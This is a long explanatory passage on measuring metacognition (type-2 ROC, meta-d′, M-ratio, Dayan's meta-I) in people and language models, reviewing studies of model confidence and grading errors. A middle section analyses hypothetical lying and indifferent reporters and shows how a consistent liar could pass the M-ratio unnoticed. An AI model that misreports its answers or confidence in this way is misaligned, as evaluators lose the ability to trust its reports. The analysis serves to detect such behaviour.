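Researchers can score confidence against accuracy by adapting the ROC curve from signal detection theory. If a reporter rates its confidence from 1 to 4, a researcher first counts only a 4 as high confidence, then a 3 or 4, then anything above 1. At each cutoff, the type-2 hit rate is the share of right answers that got high confidence, and the type-2 false-alarm rate is the share of wrong answers that did. Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate gives the type-2 ROC curve. The area under it is the chance that a random right answer got a higher rating than a random wrong one, counting ties as half. Two reporters that are equally good at telling their right answers from their wrong ones should have the same area, even if one gives higher ratings overall.

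Fleming and Lau advise against putting the type-2 rates into the ordinary formula for d′, because confidence in right and wrong answers doesn't follow normal distributions with equal spread, even when the underlying evidence does.

A different problem with the area is that it depends on how well the reporter does the original task. Guggenmos (2021), in *Measuring metacognitive performance*, explains that a harder task forces more guesses, and nobody can tell which guesses will turn out right. Suppose an observer's criterion is midway between the two distributions and its confidence depends perfectly on the strength of its evidence. The area under its type-2 curve is about 0.66 if its d′ is 1, 0.80 if d′ is 2 and 0.90 if d′ is 3, even though it uses its evidence perfectly in all three cases.

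This matters for the well-known claim by the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning that incompetent people also can't recognize their own incompetence. Fleming and Lau point out that people whose answers rest on weaker evidence should be expected to assess themselves less reliably, even if they use that evidence as well as anyone. Kruger and Dunning also compared performance with a single overall self-rating, which can't separate a general tendency to give high ratings from an inability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

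### Meta-d′ step by step

In 2012, Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau proposed meta-d′, a measure that corrects for task performance. It is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. Dividing meta-d′ by the actual d′ gives the M-ratio, a measure of metacognitive efficiency.

Suppose a reporter has the same counts as the candid reporter described earlier, which give d′ = 2 and c = 0. It gets 1,682 answers right and 318 wrong. If it gives high confidence to 799 of the right answers and 64 of the wrong ones, its type-2 hit rate is 47.5% and its type-2 false-alarm rate is 20%.

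The next step is to work out the ratings of an ideal observer, which bases its confidence on the same evidence as its answers and adds no noise. It is more confident the further the evidence is from its criterion. If it gives high confidence whenever that distance is more than $t$ standard deviations, then with $c = 0$ its type-2 rates are

$$H_2 = \frac{\Phi(d'/2 - t)}{\Phi(d'/2)} \qquad\qquad F_2 = \frac{\Phi(-d'/2 - t)}{\Phi(-d'/2)}$$

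$\Phi(x)$ is the share of the normal curve that lies below $x$, so it is the inverse of $z$. The top of the first fraction is the chance of being both right and highly confident, and the bottom is the chance of being right. The second fraction is the same ratio for wrong answers. Raising $t$ from zero traces out the whole curve.

With a d′ of 2, the ideal observer reaches a type-2 false-alarm rate of 20% when $t$ is about 0.86, and its type-2 hit rate is then 66%. The actual reporter managed only 47.5%. We can therefore lower the ideal observer's d′ until its curve passes through the reporter's point. A d′ of 1.6 still gives a hit rate of 57%, but a d′ of 1.2 gives 47.5%. So meta-d′ is 1.2, and

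$$\text{M-ratio} = \frac{\text{meta-}d'}{d'} = \frac{1.2}{2.0} = 0.6$$

The reporter's confidence is as informative as it would be if it were based on evidence with 60% of the signal strength of the evidence behind its answers. With more than two levels of confidence, a single curve probably won't pass through every point. *HMeta-d* (Fleming, 2017) describes the usual solution, in which software keeps the criterion at its observed value and searches for the meta-d′ that makes the ratings most likely.

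Fleming also shows that the method can recover a known fault. He simulated an observer with a d′ of 2 and added noise to the evidence behind its confidence but not to the evidence behind its answers. The estimated d′ stayed at 2.0 and the M-ratio fell to about 0.64.

The ratio can also exceed 1, which means that the ratings separate right answers from wrong ones better than the evidence behind the answers alone would allow. Fleming suggests that people may get the extra information from hunches, further processing of what they saw, or knowledge of what else affected their performance.

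### When answers and confidence come apart in people

In blindsight, people with damage to the brain's primary visual cortex can respond accurately to things they say they can't see. *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account* describes the 1974 experiments with a patient, DB. When the researchers asked him to move his eyes to where he guessed a light had flashed, the movements matched its position only weakly. The match was very clear when he reached with a finger instead, especially for larger lights. He also distinguished an X from an O, and horizontal from vertical lines, well above chance.

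In *Post-decision wagering objectively measures awareness*, Persaud, McLeod and Cowey (2007) asked another patient, GY, to bet money on his answers. After correct answers about stimuli in his blind field, he placed the larger bet only 48% of the time. They took this as evidence that he didn't know his answers were right, since someone who knew would have bet high and earned more. People in two other tasks, a card-gambling game and a task about hidden rules in strings of letters, also failed to maximize their winnings by betting high after correct answers.

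The 48% is weaker evidence than it looks. Fleming and Dolan (2010), in *Effects of loss aversion on post-decision wagering*, found that changing the size of the bets can change how often people bet high, because people dislike losing money. The 48% is also only a type-2 hit rate, the share of correct answers after which GY bet high. His bets would have been quite informative if he had also bet high after 10% of his wrong answers, but worthless if he had done so after 48% of them. A type-2 curve or meta-d′ uses the rates of high bets after both correct and wrong answers.

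*Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases* (2023) describes blindsight as a fairly normal d′ with a very low meta-d′, and reproduces this pattern in an artificial neural network trained to make visual judgements and rate its confidence in them. Reducing the activity in the network's first layer to 1% of normal left its d′ high but lowered its meta-d′ to about zero. The network still had evidence that could guide its answers, but its confidence no longer depended on whether those answers were right.

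Researchers dispute whether the same thing happens in patients. *Seeing without Seeing?* (2008) points out that most studies had only let patients answer yes or no when asked whether they saw something, which might hide faint conscious vision. *The nature of blindsight* (2022) reports a result that favours unconscious processing: the patient GY did well when reporting which way an arrow pointed, but performed at chance when he had to give the opposite direction. Evidence that guides a direct answer may therefore be unavailable for deliberately giving the opposite one, so failing to score below chance on request doesn't show that the evidence is missing.

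In *Blind Insight* (2014), Scott, Dienes and colleagues looked for the reverse pattern, in which answers are no better than chance but confidence still tracks whether they are right. They used data from 450 students who had memorised strings of letters without being told that complex rules set the letters' order. The students then learned that there were rules, and judged whether each of 60 or 64 new strings obeyed them, as half did. They also rated how likely each judgement was to be right, from 50% (a guess) to 100%.

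Scott and colleagues chose students with a d′ of zero or less on the first three quarters of the test and analysed only their answers on the last quarter. Using the same scores for both steps would have been circular, because some students would have done badly by luck. (They first tried choosing students by their scores on half the test, but those students did better than chance on the other half.) On the last quarter, these 33 students had an average d′ of −0.06 but a meta-d′ of 1.10, with a standard error of 0.43. The 165 students who had scored above chance earlier had an average meta-d′ of 0.72, which was not significantly different.

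The information was in the answers that students called guesses, which were right only 42% of the time, compared with 50% for answers given with some confidence. It is unlikely that students were sometimes pressing the wrong button, noticing, and reporting no confidence, because that would require real knowledge, which should have made their confident answers right at least 58% of the time. In simulations, unequal spread in the evidence or a wandering criterion rarely produced results like these. Scott and colleagues suggest that some process detected errors but was not available when the students chose their answers.

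This is weak evidence for blind insight. Each of the 33 students contributed only about 16 answers, and the main result was only moderately significant (p = 0.028). The M-ratio is useless here, since dividing the average meta-d′ by the average d′ gives about −18. If the finding holds up, it contradicts the standard theory, in which the answer and the confidence come from the same evidence, so confidence can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones when d′ is zero.

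### What the measures make of a misreporter

Blind insight resembles what we would expect from a reporter that ignores its evidence when it answers but uses it when it rates its confidence. The table gives predictions for this reporter and several others. We derived them from the definitions, not from experiments. Every reporter except the ignorant one has internal evidence with a d′ of 2, and the indifferent ones choose their answers by tossing a coin.

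| Reporter | What its confidence depends on | d′ | Meta-d′ | M-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Strength of the evidence | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Consistent liar | Strength of the evidence | −2 | −2 | 1 |
| Consistent liar | Chance that the stated answer is right | −2 | Positive | Negative |
| Indifferent | Chance that the stated answer is right | 0 | Above 3 | Undefined |
| Indifferent | Nothing relevant | 0 | 0 | Undefined |
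| Ignorant | Nothing relevant | 0 | 0 | Undefined |

The first liar gives the opposite of what its evidence supports and sounds most certain when the evidence is strongest. Strong evidence usually points to the truth, so its most confident answers are usually wrong. Its d′ and meta-d′ are both negative, and the M-ratio (meta-d′ divided by d′) is 1, the same as for a perfectly honest reporter. A researcher who publishes only the M-ratio would miss the lie. Many researchers would exclude this reporter before then. Guggenmos, for example, kept only people with a d′ above 0.5. That cutoff makes sense for removing people who didn't try, but it also removes anyone who reliably lies.

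If the liar rated its confidence honestly, it would give its lowest ratings to the answers it was most certain were false. Its ratings would then be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, which would make meta-d′ positive and the ratio negative. A model instructed to answer wrongly might do this, though it is hard to see why other liars would.

The indifferent reporter with candid confidence is the most useful case. Its answers contain no information, but it gives a low rating when an answer happens to contradict its evidence. A random right answer would get a higher rating than a random wrong one about 92% of the time. For an honest reporter with the same evidence, the figure would be only 80%, because its answers always agree with its evidence and its ratings can only separate strong evidence from weak. An ideal observer would need a d′ of roughly 3.3 to reach 92%, so meta-d′ overstates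 how good the indifferent reporter's internal evidence is, though it correctly shows that the reporter has evidence its answers didn't use.

That finding doesn't establish indifference by itself. An honest reporter could produce the same pattern if it thought of something relevant after answering. The rating scale matters too. Scott and colleagues' scale started at 50%, so students who thought an answer was probably wrong couldn't say so.

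These measures can't distinguish a model that misreports the truth from one that never tracks it if the model also misreports its confidence. An indifferent reporter that picks whatever rating sounds authoritative has the same d′ and meta-d′ as a model that knows nothing. So does a liar that reverses a random half of its answers and bases its confidence on the strength of its evidence. Its right and wrong answers are equally likely to rest on strong evidence, so its confidence can't separate them.

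### Problems with the M-ratio

Even with cooperative people, researchers disagree about how informative an M-ratio is. In *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, Rahnev (2025) compared 17 measures on six large datasets. To check that they measured roughly the right thing, he first lowered the confidence ratings of some right answers by one point and raised those of some wrong ones. All 17 measures fell, as they should. In one dataset, the average meta-d′ dropped from 1.14 to 0.98 when he altered the ratings for 2% of the answers, and to 0.72 when he altered 6%.

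The M-ratio was designed to remove the effect of task difficulty, and it largely does. From the hardest to the easiest condition in Rahnev's data, meta-d′ rose by 2.47 standard deviations on average, while the M-ratio fell by 0.18. Guggenmos found a similar decline in a large public collection of confidence experiments, where each additional unit of d′ went with an M-ratio about 0.08 lower. These effects are small enough to ignore in some studies, but they matter more when a study has a very large sample or compares a strong performer with a weak one. Subtracting d′ from meta-d′ instead of dividing is worse, and Guggenmos recommends against it.

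M-ratio also depends somewhat on the overall level of confidence. When Rahnev recoded ratings to make people look more confident, their M-ratios rose by 0.27 standard deviations on average.

*Measures of metacognitive efficiency across cognitive models of decision confidence* (2026) explains why such dependence is hard to remove. It simulated reporters under six theories of how confidence arises. The M-ratio was unaffected by performance and criteria under only one of them. Under the others, the effect ranged from negligible to very large, depending on the theory and its settings. The M-ratio could therefore differ between two conditions because performance or the placement of a criterion changed, even if metacognitive efficiency stayed the same.

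Guggenmos describes a further problem. Mixing easy and hard questions inflates the M-ratio compared with a test of uniform difficulty, because people can look insightful by giving high confidence to the easy questions and low confidence to the hard ones. Most experiments on human perception can keep difficulty nearly constant by fixing the strength of a stimulus, but this is much harder with questions about facts.

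M-ratio estimates are also noisy. Among people with at least 400 answers and a d′ above 0.5, Guggenmos found that 2.4% had negative M-ratios and 4% had ratios above 1.5. With fewer than 400 answers in each half of the data, the M-ratios from the two halves correlated at 0.6 or less. Rahnev found much better agreement between halves, above 0.83 with 100 answers, but poor reliability across days, at 0.16 with 50 answers and 0.42 with 400. This is a serious problem for studies that rank people by their insight. It is less of a problem when comparing two conditions in the same person, because that doesn't require stable differences between people.

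Hierarchical estimation can help when each person gives few answers. Fleming's method fits the whole group at once rather than each person separately, so precise estimates count for more and uncertain ones move toward the group average. It also handles empty cells, such as when someone has no high-confidence wrong answers, without the small artificial counts that other methods add. Mazancieux and colleagues used it with only 40 questions per task and found that efficiency was correlated in five of six pairs of tasks, including tests of general knowledge and visual perception. However, the method makes estimates more precise without making them more valid. In Guggenmos's data, the hierarchical M-ratio depended on performance more strongly than the ordinary one, falling by 0.19 per unit of d′.

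Another approach is to model how confidence goes wrong. In one model that Rahnev tested, the answer depends on the evidence, but the cutoffs between levels of confidence vary randomly from one answer to the next. The amount of variation, called meta-noise, measures metacognitive ability. A second model, CASANDRE, assumes that people are unsure how reliable their own evidence is. Its measure, meta-uncertainty, is how unsure they are. Both measures removed the effect of task performance about as well as the M-ratio did. They erred in opposite directions, so a result that holds for both is more convincing. However, meta-uncertainty was substantially less precise than the other measures, and both meta-noise and meta-uncertainty depend on their models being roughly right.

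Dayan's measure, meta-I, avoids modelling the evidence altogether. It asks how much a confidence rating reduces an outsider's uncertainty about whether the answer is right. The unit of uncertainty is the bit, and one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. If $r$ records whether an answer is right and $c$ is now the confidence rating, not the criterion, then

$$\text{meta-}I = H(r) - H(r \mid c)$$

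where $H(r)$ is the uncertainty before seeing the rating and $H(r \mid c)$ is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. For something that happens with probability $p$, the uncertainty is $-p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$.

Dayan works this out for a person who judged the tilt of 998 faint patterns and got 855 right, which gives $H(r)$ = 0.593 bits. Of the 420 answers with high confidence, 415 were right, leaving 0.093 bits of uncertainty about each. Of the 578 with low confidence, 440 were right, leaving 0.793 bits. The result is

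$$\text{meta-}I = 0.593 - \frac{420}{998}(0.093) - \frac{578}{998}(0.793) \approx 0.094 \text{ bits}$$

The ratings removed about 16% of the original uncertainty. This percentage, meta-I divided by $H(r)$, is one of Dayan's two measures of efficiency. The other divides meta-I by that of an ideal observer with the same d′, and it usually agrees closely with the M-ratio.

The percentage still works when answers are at chance, where the M-ratio breaks down. The coin-tossing reporter's candid confidence would remove about 49% of the uncertainty about its answers. Dayan simulated a less extreme case, in which the actor had a d′ of 1 and the rater had much better evidence of its own. The M-ratio, which has no natural ceiling, was 4.5, and the ratings removed about 70% of the uncertainty.

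Meta-I rises with the number of confidence levels if the reporter uses them well, so comparisons need the same scale. Estimates from limited data can be biased and need correction. Meta-I also doesn't distinguish high confidence in right answers from high confidence in wrong ones. Ratings that are always high for wrong answers and low for right ones are as informative to an outsider as the reverse, so the consistent liar in the second row of the table gets the same meta-I as the honest reporter and differs only in the sign of d′.

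## Do measures of metacognition work on language models?

Computing an M-ratio requires a reporter to choose between two answers and rate its confidence hundreds or thousands of times. People get tired long before that, but language models don't, so noise should be less of a problem than in studies of people. The two-answer requirement is harder to meet, because most of what people ask language models has no fixed pair of answers, and researchers who applied the ratio anyway have had problems.

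### Two answers and a rating

Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, ran a close version of the textbook experiment on three models from 2025: OpenAI's GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models judged whether a text was positive or negative in the first task, whether a sentence came from speech or writing in the second, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from a sentence in the third. Each model judged 20,000 items in the first task and 10,000 in each of the others. Each item had its own conversation, and the model gave its answer and a confidence rating from 1 to 5 in the same reply.

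| Task | Model | d′ | Meta-d′ | M-ratio | Type-2 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | GPT-5 | 3.24 | 2.77 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| | DeepSeek | 3.24 | 2.25 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| | Mistral | 3.27 | 2.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Speech or writing | GPT-5 | 2.31 | 2.00 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| | DeepSeek | 2.52 | 1.65 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| | Mistral | 2.30 | 1.77 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Missing "the" | GPT-5 | 2.84 | 2.35 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
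| | DeepSeek | 1.26 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| | Mistral | 1.24 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

All nine M-ratios are below 1, so the ratings never captured everything that the answers reflected, but they captured most of it.

The type-2 AUROC depends on task difficulty as well as self-knowledge. GPT-5's AUROC dropped from 0.87 on the first task to 0.73 on the second, while its M-ratio barely changed. The second task was harder, which lowers the AUROC even for an ideal observer, so the drop does not by itself indicate less self-knowledge. Across the nine combinations, the rank correlation between AUROC and d′ was 0.9.

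The two measures can even give opposite rankings. DeepSeek on the first task has a higher AUROC than Mistral on the second (0.80 against 0.67) but a lower M-ratio (0.69 against 0.77). Servajean and Servajean chose this comparison to illustrate the difference, but it is slightly artificial because both the model and the task differ. Within a single task, the two measures mostly ranked the models the same way.

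They attribute the reversal to the difference in d′, but ties probably contributed. Outside the first task, Mistral used almost only two of the five ratings, so many pairs of right and wrong answers had the same rating, and AUROC counts each tied pair as half. An ideal observer with Mistral's meta-d′ of 1.77 would reach an AUROC of about 0.77 on a fine-grained scale, ten points above Mistral's actual score. Ties affect meta-d′ less because the method assumes a shape for the whole curve and fits it to the available points. With so few points, though, the estimate depends heavily on the assumed shape.

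When DeepSeek and Mistral gave their lowest confidence rating on the first task, they were right less than half the time. This resembles the behaviour of the reporters in the previous section who know more than their answers show, but an off-centre criterion can produce the same pattern without misreporting. If a model calls a text positive only when the evidence is strong, it will call some texts negative even though its evidence slightly favours positive, and those will be among its least confident answers. Each model gave its lowest rating to less than 2% of its answers.

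The table isn't a good guide to which company's model has the best metacognition, because GPT-5 reasoned before it replied and DeepSeek ran with its reasoning mode switched off. The experiment does show that the method used on humans can be applied to language models without modification and gives sensible, fairly precise numbers. The models had no reason to misreport anything, so a shortfall in the ratio here means that confidence was a noisy readout.

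### Why open questions break the ratio

Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, tried the same idea on questions that a model answers in its own words. The study used four small models: Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and two versions of Llama-3-8B, one trained to follow instructions and a "base" version trained only to predict text. Each model answered 5,000 trivia questions and 3,000 questions from the Natural Questions dataset at seven settings, for a total of 224,000 answers. Cacioli measured confidence as the average log-probability of the tokens in each answer, rather than asking the models how confident they were.

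The first version of the paper scored this confidence with the M-ratio. Cacioli later withdrew those scores because of a problem that will affect anyone who applies the standard software to open questions.

In a two-choice task, d′ depends on which answer the model gave to each kind of item, while meta-d′ depends on how confident it was when right and when wrong. Open questions don't have two kinds of item or a pair of responses, so there is no hit rate or false-alarm rate to calculate. To run the software anyway, a researcher has to treat right answers as one kind of item, wrong answers as the other, and high confidence as the response. But then d′ measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which is what meta-d′ is supposed to measure, so dividing meta-d′ by d′ only compares two estimates of the same quantity.

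Suppose that confidence in right answers and confidence in wrong answers both follow normal distributions with equal spread. If a model's AUROC is 0.6, the two distributions are 0.36 standard deviations apart, and d′ and meta-d′ are both 0.36. If the AUROC is 0.9, both are 1.81. The M-ratio is therefore 1 whether the model's confidence is nearly worthless or excellent. It differs from 1 only when the spreads differ. Cacioli found this pattern in the data, where the ratios had a rank correlation of 0.95 with a measure of how unequal the spreads were.

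The replacement, which Dayan proposed, is the percentage of the uncertainty about whether an answer is right that disappears once we know the model's confidence. Calculating it requires only right-or-wrong marks and a confidence value. In the paper's third version, from July 2026, the percentage on the trivia questions ranged from 15% for Gemma to 30% for the base version of Llama. Every model scored lowest on science and technology, where Gemma's confidence removed only 8% of the uncertainty.

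These differences matter in practice for a system that answers only when it is confident. Keeping the more confident half of its answers raised the base Llama's accuracy from 47.8% to 74.0%, and Gemma's from 62.7% to 80.1%. Across all four models, the gain was larger when confidence removed a larger share of the uncertainty. This is partly to be expected, because both measures are calculated from the same confidence values and the same marks. Gemma's confidence was the least informative of the four, but the answers it kept were still more accurate than the base Llama's.

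Unlike the measure it replaced, Cacioli's percentage doesn't compare confidence with the evidence behind the answers. A low value could mean either that the model had little evidence or that its confidence didn't reflect the evidence it had. The percentage also ranked the four models in the same order as the AUROC did on both sets of questions.

### A marking error that looked like a discovery

The second version of the paper reported a more striking main result, that the models' ranking by accuracy was the exact reverse of their ranking by how well their confidence identified their mistakes. With only four models, a perfect reversal would occur by chance one time in 24, but the pattern was easy to believe because a knowledgeable model's remaining mistakes might well be subtle.

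The cause was largely the program that marked the answers. It compared each answer with a list of accepted ones and allowed for small differences in spelling, but it often rejected answers that contained the right name inside a longer sentence. People checked 1,200 of the marks and found that the program had rejected 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's. Because the error rate differed between models, it changed their order as well as lowering their scores.

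Cacioli then had the program also mark an answer correct if it contained an accepted answer word for word, and agreement with the human markers rose from 0.76 to 0.86. The table compares the trivia results in the second version of the paper with the corrected results in the third.

| Model | Accuracy, second version | Accuracy, third version | Uncertainty removed, second version | Uncertainty removed, third version |
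|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 42.7% | 56.0% | 32.8% | 20.6% |
| Llama, base | 42.8% | 47.8% | 29.2% | 30.0% |
| Llama, instruction-trained | 54.3% | 58.4% | 27.6% | 26.3% |
| Gemma | 60.0% | 62.7% | 14.3% | 15.1% |

Nearly all of the change is in Mistral, which gave the longest answers. It went from least accurate to third most accurate, and its confidence went from most informative to third most informative. On Natural Questions the drop was even larger, from 24.3% to 8.5%. The program had been counting short answers as right and long ones as wrong, and Mistral's log-probabilities probably helped to predict whether an answer was short. Its apparent knowledge of its own errors was therefore partly a correlation between its confidence and the length of its answers.

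On the trivia questions, the rank correlation between accuracy and informativeness weakened from −1.00 to −0.80. With four models, a correlation of −0.80 or lower would occur by chance one time in six. On Natural Questions the correlation is zero. Cacioli no longer claims that accuracy and informativeness are linked. The corrected figures aren't final. People checked a further sample from seven models and found that 18.4% of the answers the new program rejected were right, and this rate still differed between models by a factor of 2.4.

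This kind of error is common. *CulturalRiddles* (2026) tested models on riddles from many cultures. Marking by exact match missed about 47% of the answers that a later review accepted, and the review moved Claude Opus 4.7 Thinking from fifth place to third. *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail* (2026) compared DeepSeek and Qwen models on mathematics. Automatic marking put DeepSeek 7.9 points behind, but rechecking selected answers put it 6 points ahead. The recheck covered 70 DeepSeek answers and only 24 from Qwen, so the second figure may not be fair either. A few points of marking error are a more serious problem for measures of metacognition than for most other purposes, because these measures test how well a model's confidence predicts the marks.

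*The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (Cacioli, 2026) tested 20 leading models of early 2026 on 524 questions. After each answer in the main tasks, the model could keep the answer or withdraw it. The score was the withdrawal rate for wrong answers minus the rate for right ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first at 39 points, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, which kept nearly everything, scored −1. The paper describes the ranking by this score as largely the reverse of the ranking by accuracy, and cites the trivia study's now-withdrawn result as independent evidence of the same pattern. The battery's own data give this claim little support, since the reported correlation between accuracy and the withdrawal score is 0.16, which is close to zero and slightly positive.

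The score has two further problems. It depends on the model's criterion for withdrawing an answer, so a model that keeps every answer gets zero even if it has excellent evidence about which ones are wrong. Capable models also make few mistakes to withdraw. Claude Sonnet's best result was a difference of 93 points on one task, but it got 97.7% of that task's 88 questions right, so it had only two wrong answers to withdraw. DeepSeek R1 got every question right on four tasks, then withdrew more than 90% of its answers.

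### Changing the temperature changes the stimulus

Language models have a setting that looks as if it might shift their criterion, as changing the payoffs does for people. The temperature, $T$, controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token. If two tokens have probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ at a temperature of 1, then at temperature $T$ the odds between them become

$$\left(\frac{p_1}{p_2}\right)^{1/T}$$

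In the earlier example, a model gives "Canberra" 0.6 and "Sydney" 0.3. The odds in favour of Canberra are 1,024 to 1 at a temperature of 0.1, but only about 1.4 to 1 at a temperature of 2.

*LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) used 168,000 answers from the Mistral model and the two Llama models to test whether temperature shifts only the criterion, leaving the AUROC unchanged. The criterion did shift, but the AUROC also rose by 0.07 to 0.15 between the lowest and highest temperatures, for every model on both sets of questions. Accuracy fell at the same time. On the trivia questions, the base Llama's AUROC rose from 0.75 to 0.86 while its accuracy fell from 59.2% to 33.6%.

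The AUROC can rise with temperature because the model makes more mistakes that are easy to spot. Cacioli doesn't interpret the rise as better insight, which would be an odd result of adding randomness. A radiologist who becomes stricter is still looking at the same X-ray, but a model at a higher temperature may write a different answer. Its confidence is the probability of whatever it wrote, so the answer serves as the stimulus, and changing the temperature changes the stimulus too. At a temperature of 0.1, the model will write "Sydney" almost only when it gives Sydney a higher probability than Canberra, so the probability doesn't distinguish the error from a right answer. At a temperature of 2, it will often write "Sydney" even when it gives Canberra the higher probability, and the low probability of "Sydney" makes the error easy to detect.

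Some of the rise may also come from the analysis. Cacioli sorted the log-probabilities into 20 bins of equal width, and at low temperatures most answers probably fell into the top few. The resulting ties would pull the AUROC toward 0.5, and a higher temperature would break them by spreading the answers out. Mistral's AUROC at a temperature of 1 was 0.71 in this study, but the other paper reports 0.86 from what seem to be the same answers with the same marks.

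The marks also came from the program that later turned out to be biased. A spot check at the time showed that it missed 30.1% of right answers. Cacioli argued that this affected all conditions alike, but the later audit contradicts that, at least for comparisons between models. The trivia study repeated the temperature analysis with corrected marks, though only for temperatures between 0.3 and 1.0. Over that range, confidence stayed about as informative for Mistral, Gemma and the instruction-trained Llama. Only the base Llama's confidence became clearly more informative as its accuracy fell. So it seems right that temperature can't stand in for a change of payoffs, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

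The same study suggests that log-probabilities can be a misleading measure of evidence. Cacioli calculated the probability that each model assigned to the right answers from the answer key. In most conditions, these were no more probable than the wrong answers the model had written itself. They were 1.7 to 3.4 standard deviations more probable than wrong answers picked at random. Cacioli concludes that the models have a signal of truth, but that the familiar wording of their own errors masks it. However, the random answers may have been easy to reject as implausible, so the second comparison doesn't show that the models could tell the right answer from a plausible wrong one.

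### Ratings that fall on round numbers

Researchers can also ask the model to rate its confidence, usually from 0 to 100. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, tested how six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, used that scale on about 3,100 questions covering general knowledge, arithmetic and common misconceptions. Each model's three most common ratings made up between 78% and 92% of its total, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values. Gemini gave 68% of its answers a rating of 100, and 79% of those answers were correct. GPT-5.2's most common rating was 95, and 85% of the answers with that rating were correct.

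Models still favored multiples of five when the scale gave those numbers no special role. When Dai and Wang used a scale from 3 to 38, at least 58% of every model's ratings were multiples of five, and 21% of the smallest Qwen model's ratings fell well outside the range. When the scale ran from 60 to 100, models clustered their ratings closer to the top instead of spreading them over the new range, and their measured metacognition got worse.

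A scale from 0 to 20 did best. It did better than a scale from 0 to 100 for all seven models in that comparison, raising the M-ratio from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.82 to 0.89 for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick.

Those ratios deserve some suspicion. Dai and Wang calculate d′ from the confidence ratings of right and wrong answers, not from a choice between two responses, so Cacioli's objection seems to apply. Their formula for meta-d′ is also the ordinary d′ formula with type-2 rates put into it, which Fleming and Lau advise against. In effect, the ratio compares how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones at two different cutoffs. The upper cutoff is a fixed fraction of the scale, such as 0.9, so the ratings above it are 91 to 100 on the longest scale but only 10 on the scale from 0 to 10. A scale of 0 to 20 may well be better, and using it takes no extra work, but evidence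 from an AUROC or a proper two-choice task would be more convincing. The finding about round numbers doesn't depend on these ratios.

Round numbers affect the other measures too. If most ratings are 95 or 100, the type-2 curve has only one or two useful points, and the groups used to calculate the expected calibration error are mostly empty.

### Turning many options into two

Multiple-choice tests are the most common source of questions with known answers, and they can be adapted to fit the theory. *Decoupling Metacognition from Cognition* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, AAAI 2025) presents a framework that pairs the right option with each wrong option in turn, so a question with four options becomes three questions with two. Each pair appears in both orders so that a preference for the first option cancels out. The framework then uses the model's answers and stated confidence to calculate a ratio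 that works much like the M-ratio.

They tried it on three models that are now obsolete. When asked directly for a confidence rating, Llama 2 scored 0.25, GPT-3.5 scored 0.32 and GPT-4 scored 0.36. All three scored higher when confidence was measured by how often they gave the same answer over repeated attempts, with GPT-4 reaching 0.72. For GPT-4, the way confidence was measured therefore made more difference to the score than switching to another model did.

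Wang and colleagues argue that the framework separates metacognition from ability because the scores hardly change between subjects. GPT-3.5's scores on eight sets of questions, from arithmetic to business ethics, all fell between 0.319 and 0.328 when it rated its confidence directly, while its AUROC and calibration error varied widely. Stability alone is weak evidence, since a formula that always returned 0.32 would also be stable. The scores also seem too close together, because eight separate estimates of a similar ratio should differ by more than 0.01 through sampling error alone, even if the true values were identical. In the speech-or-writing task, Servajean and Servajean had 10,000 answers from each model, and the M-ratios were still uncertain by about 0.06 in either direction. Perhaps the fitting procedure, which starts from the model's actual d′ and requires accuracy to rise with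 every step in confidence, keeps the estimates close together.

Pairing the options is useful whatever the explanation. But the pairs from one question aren't independent, so 6,000 answers built from 1,000 questions carry less information than 6,000 independent answers.

### Tasks that permit the measurement

Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) observe in their survey, *Metacognition in LLMs*, that methods based on signal detection usually need a restricted answer format or an outside judgement of whether answers are right. The M-ratio needs items with two possible answers, built so that the researcher already knows which is correct. Statements that are either true or false meet this requirement, as does a choice between two statements shown side by side. Servajean and Servajean mention the side-by-side format as an improvement on their own design because it makes the assumption of equal spread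 more plausible.

A test's difficulty needs as much care as its format, because the measures compare right answers with wrong ones and need plenty of both. A d′ of 3.2 with a neutral criterion means only about 5% of answers are wrong, which is why the first task in that study needed 20,000 items. Cacioli also ran a four-option test alongside the temperature study, but the instruction-trained Llama got 97.5% of it right, leaving too few wrong answers for a precise estimate. Most existing tests would be even easier for the leading models of late 2026.

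Difficulty should also be fairly even, because mixing easy and hard items makes anyone's confidence look insightful. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) reports a high AUROC of 0.88 for diagnostic judgements in which the researchers controlled how strongly the evidence pointed one way, but the pool included both clear and borderline cases. After adjustment for the strength and completeness of the evidence and the format of the prompt, confidence was still about five points higher for right answers than for wrong ones. That smaller difference is better evidence than the AUROC that confidence tracked whether an answer was right and not just how hard the case looked.

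Multiple-choice answers can still be marked incorrectly. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the marking program treated the last option letter a model mentioned as its answer. Models lost marks when they gave the right letter and then explained why the others were wrong, which gave a model that wrote less a false advantage of 29.8 points.

For open questions, researchers can use the AUROC or Dayan's measure, provided people check a sample of the marks for each model separately, but they can't calculate an M-ratio. To do that, they could turn each fact into a pair of statements, such as "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and "The capital of Australia is Sydney", and ask for a verdict and a rating on each in separate conversations. This supplies everything the theory requires, but it tests recognition rather than recall. As Calderon and colleagues found, models often fail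 to recall facts they have stored, so a model might judge both statements correctly and still write "Sydney" when a user asks for the capital.

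## Does a model's stated confidence match its internal evidence?

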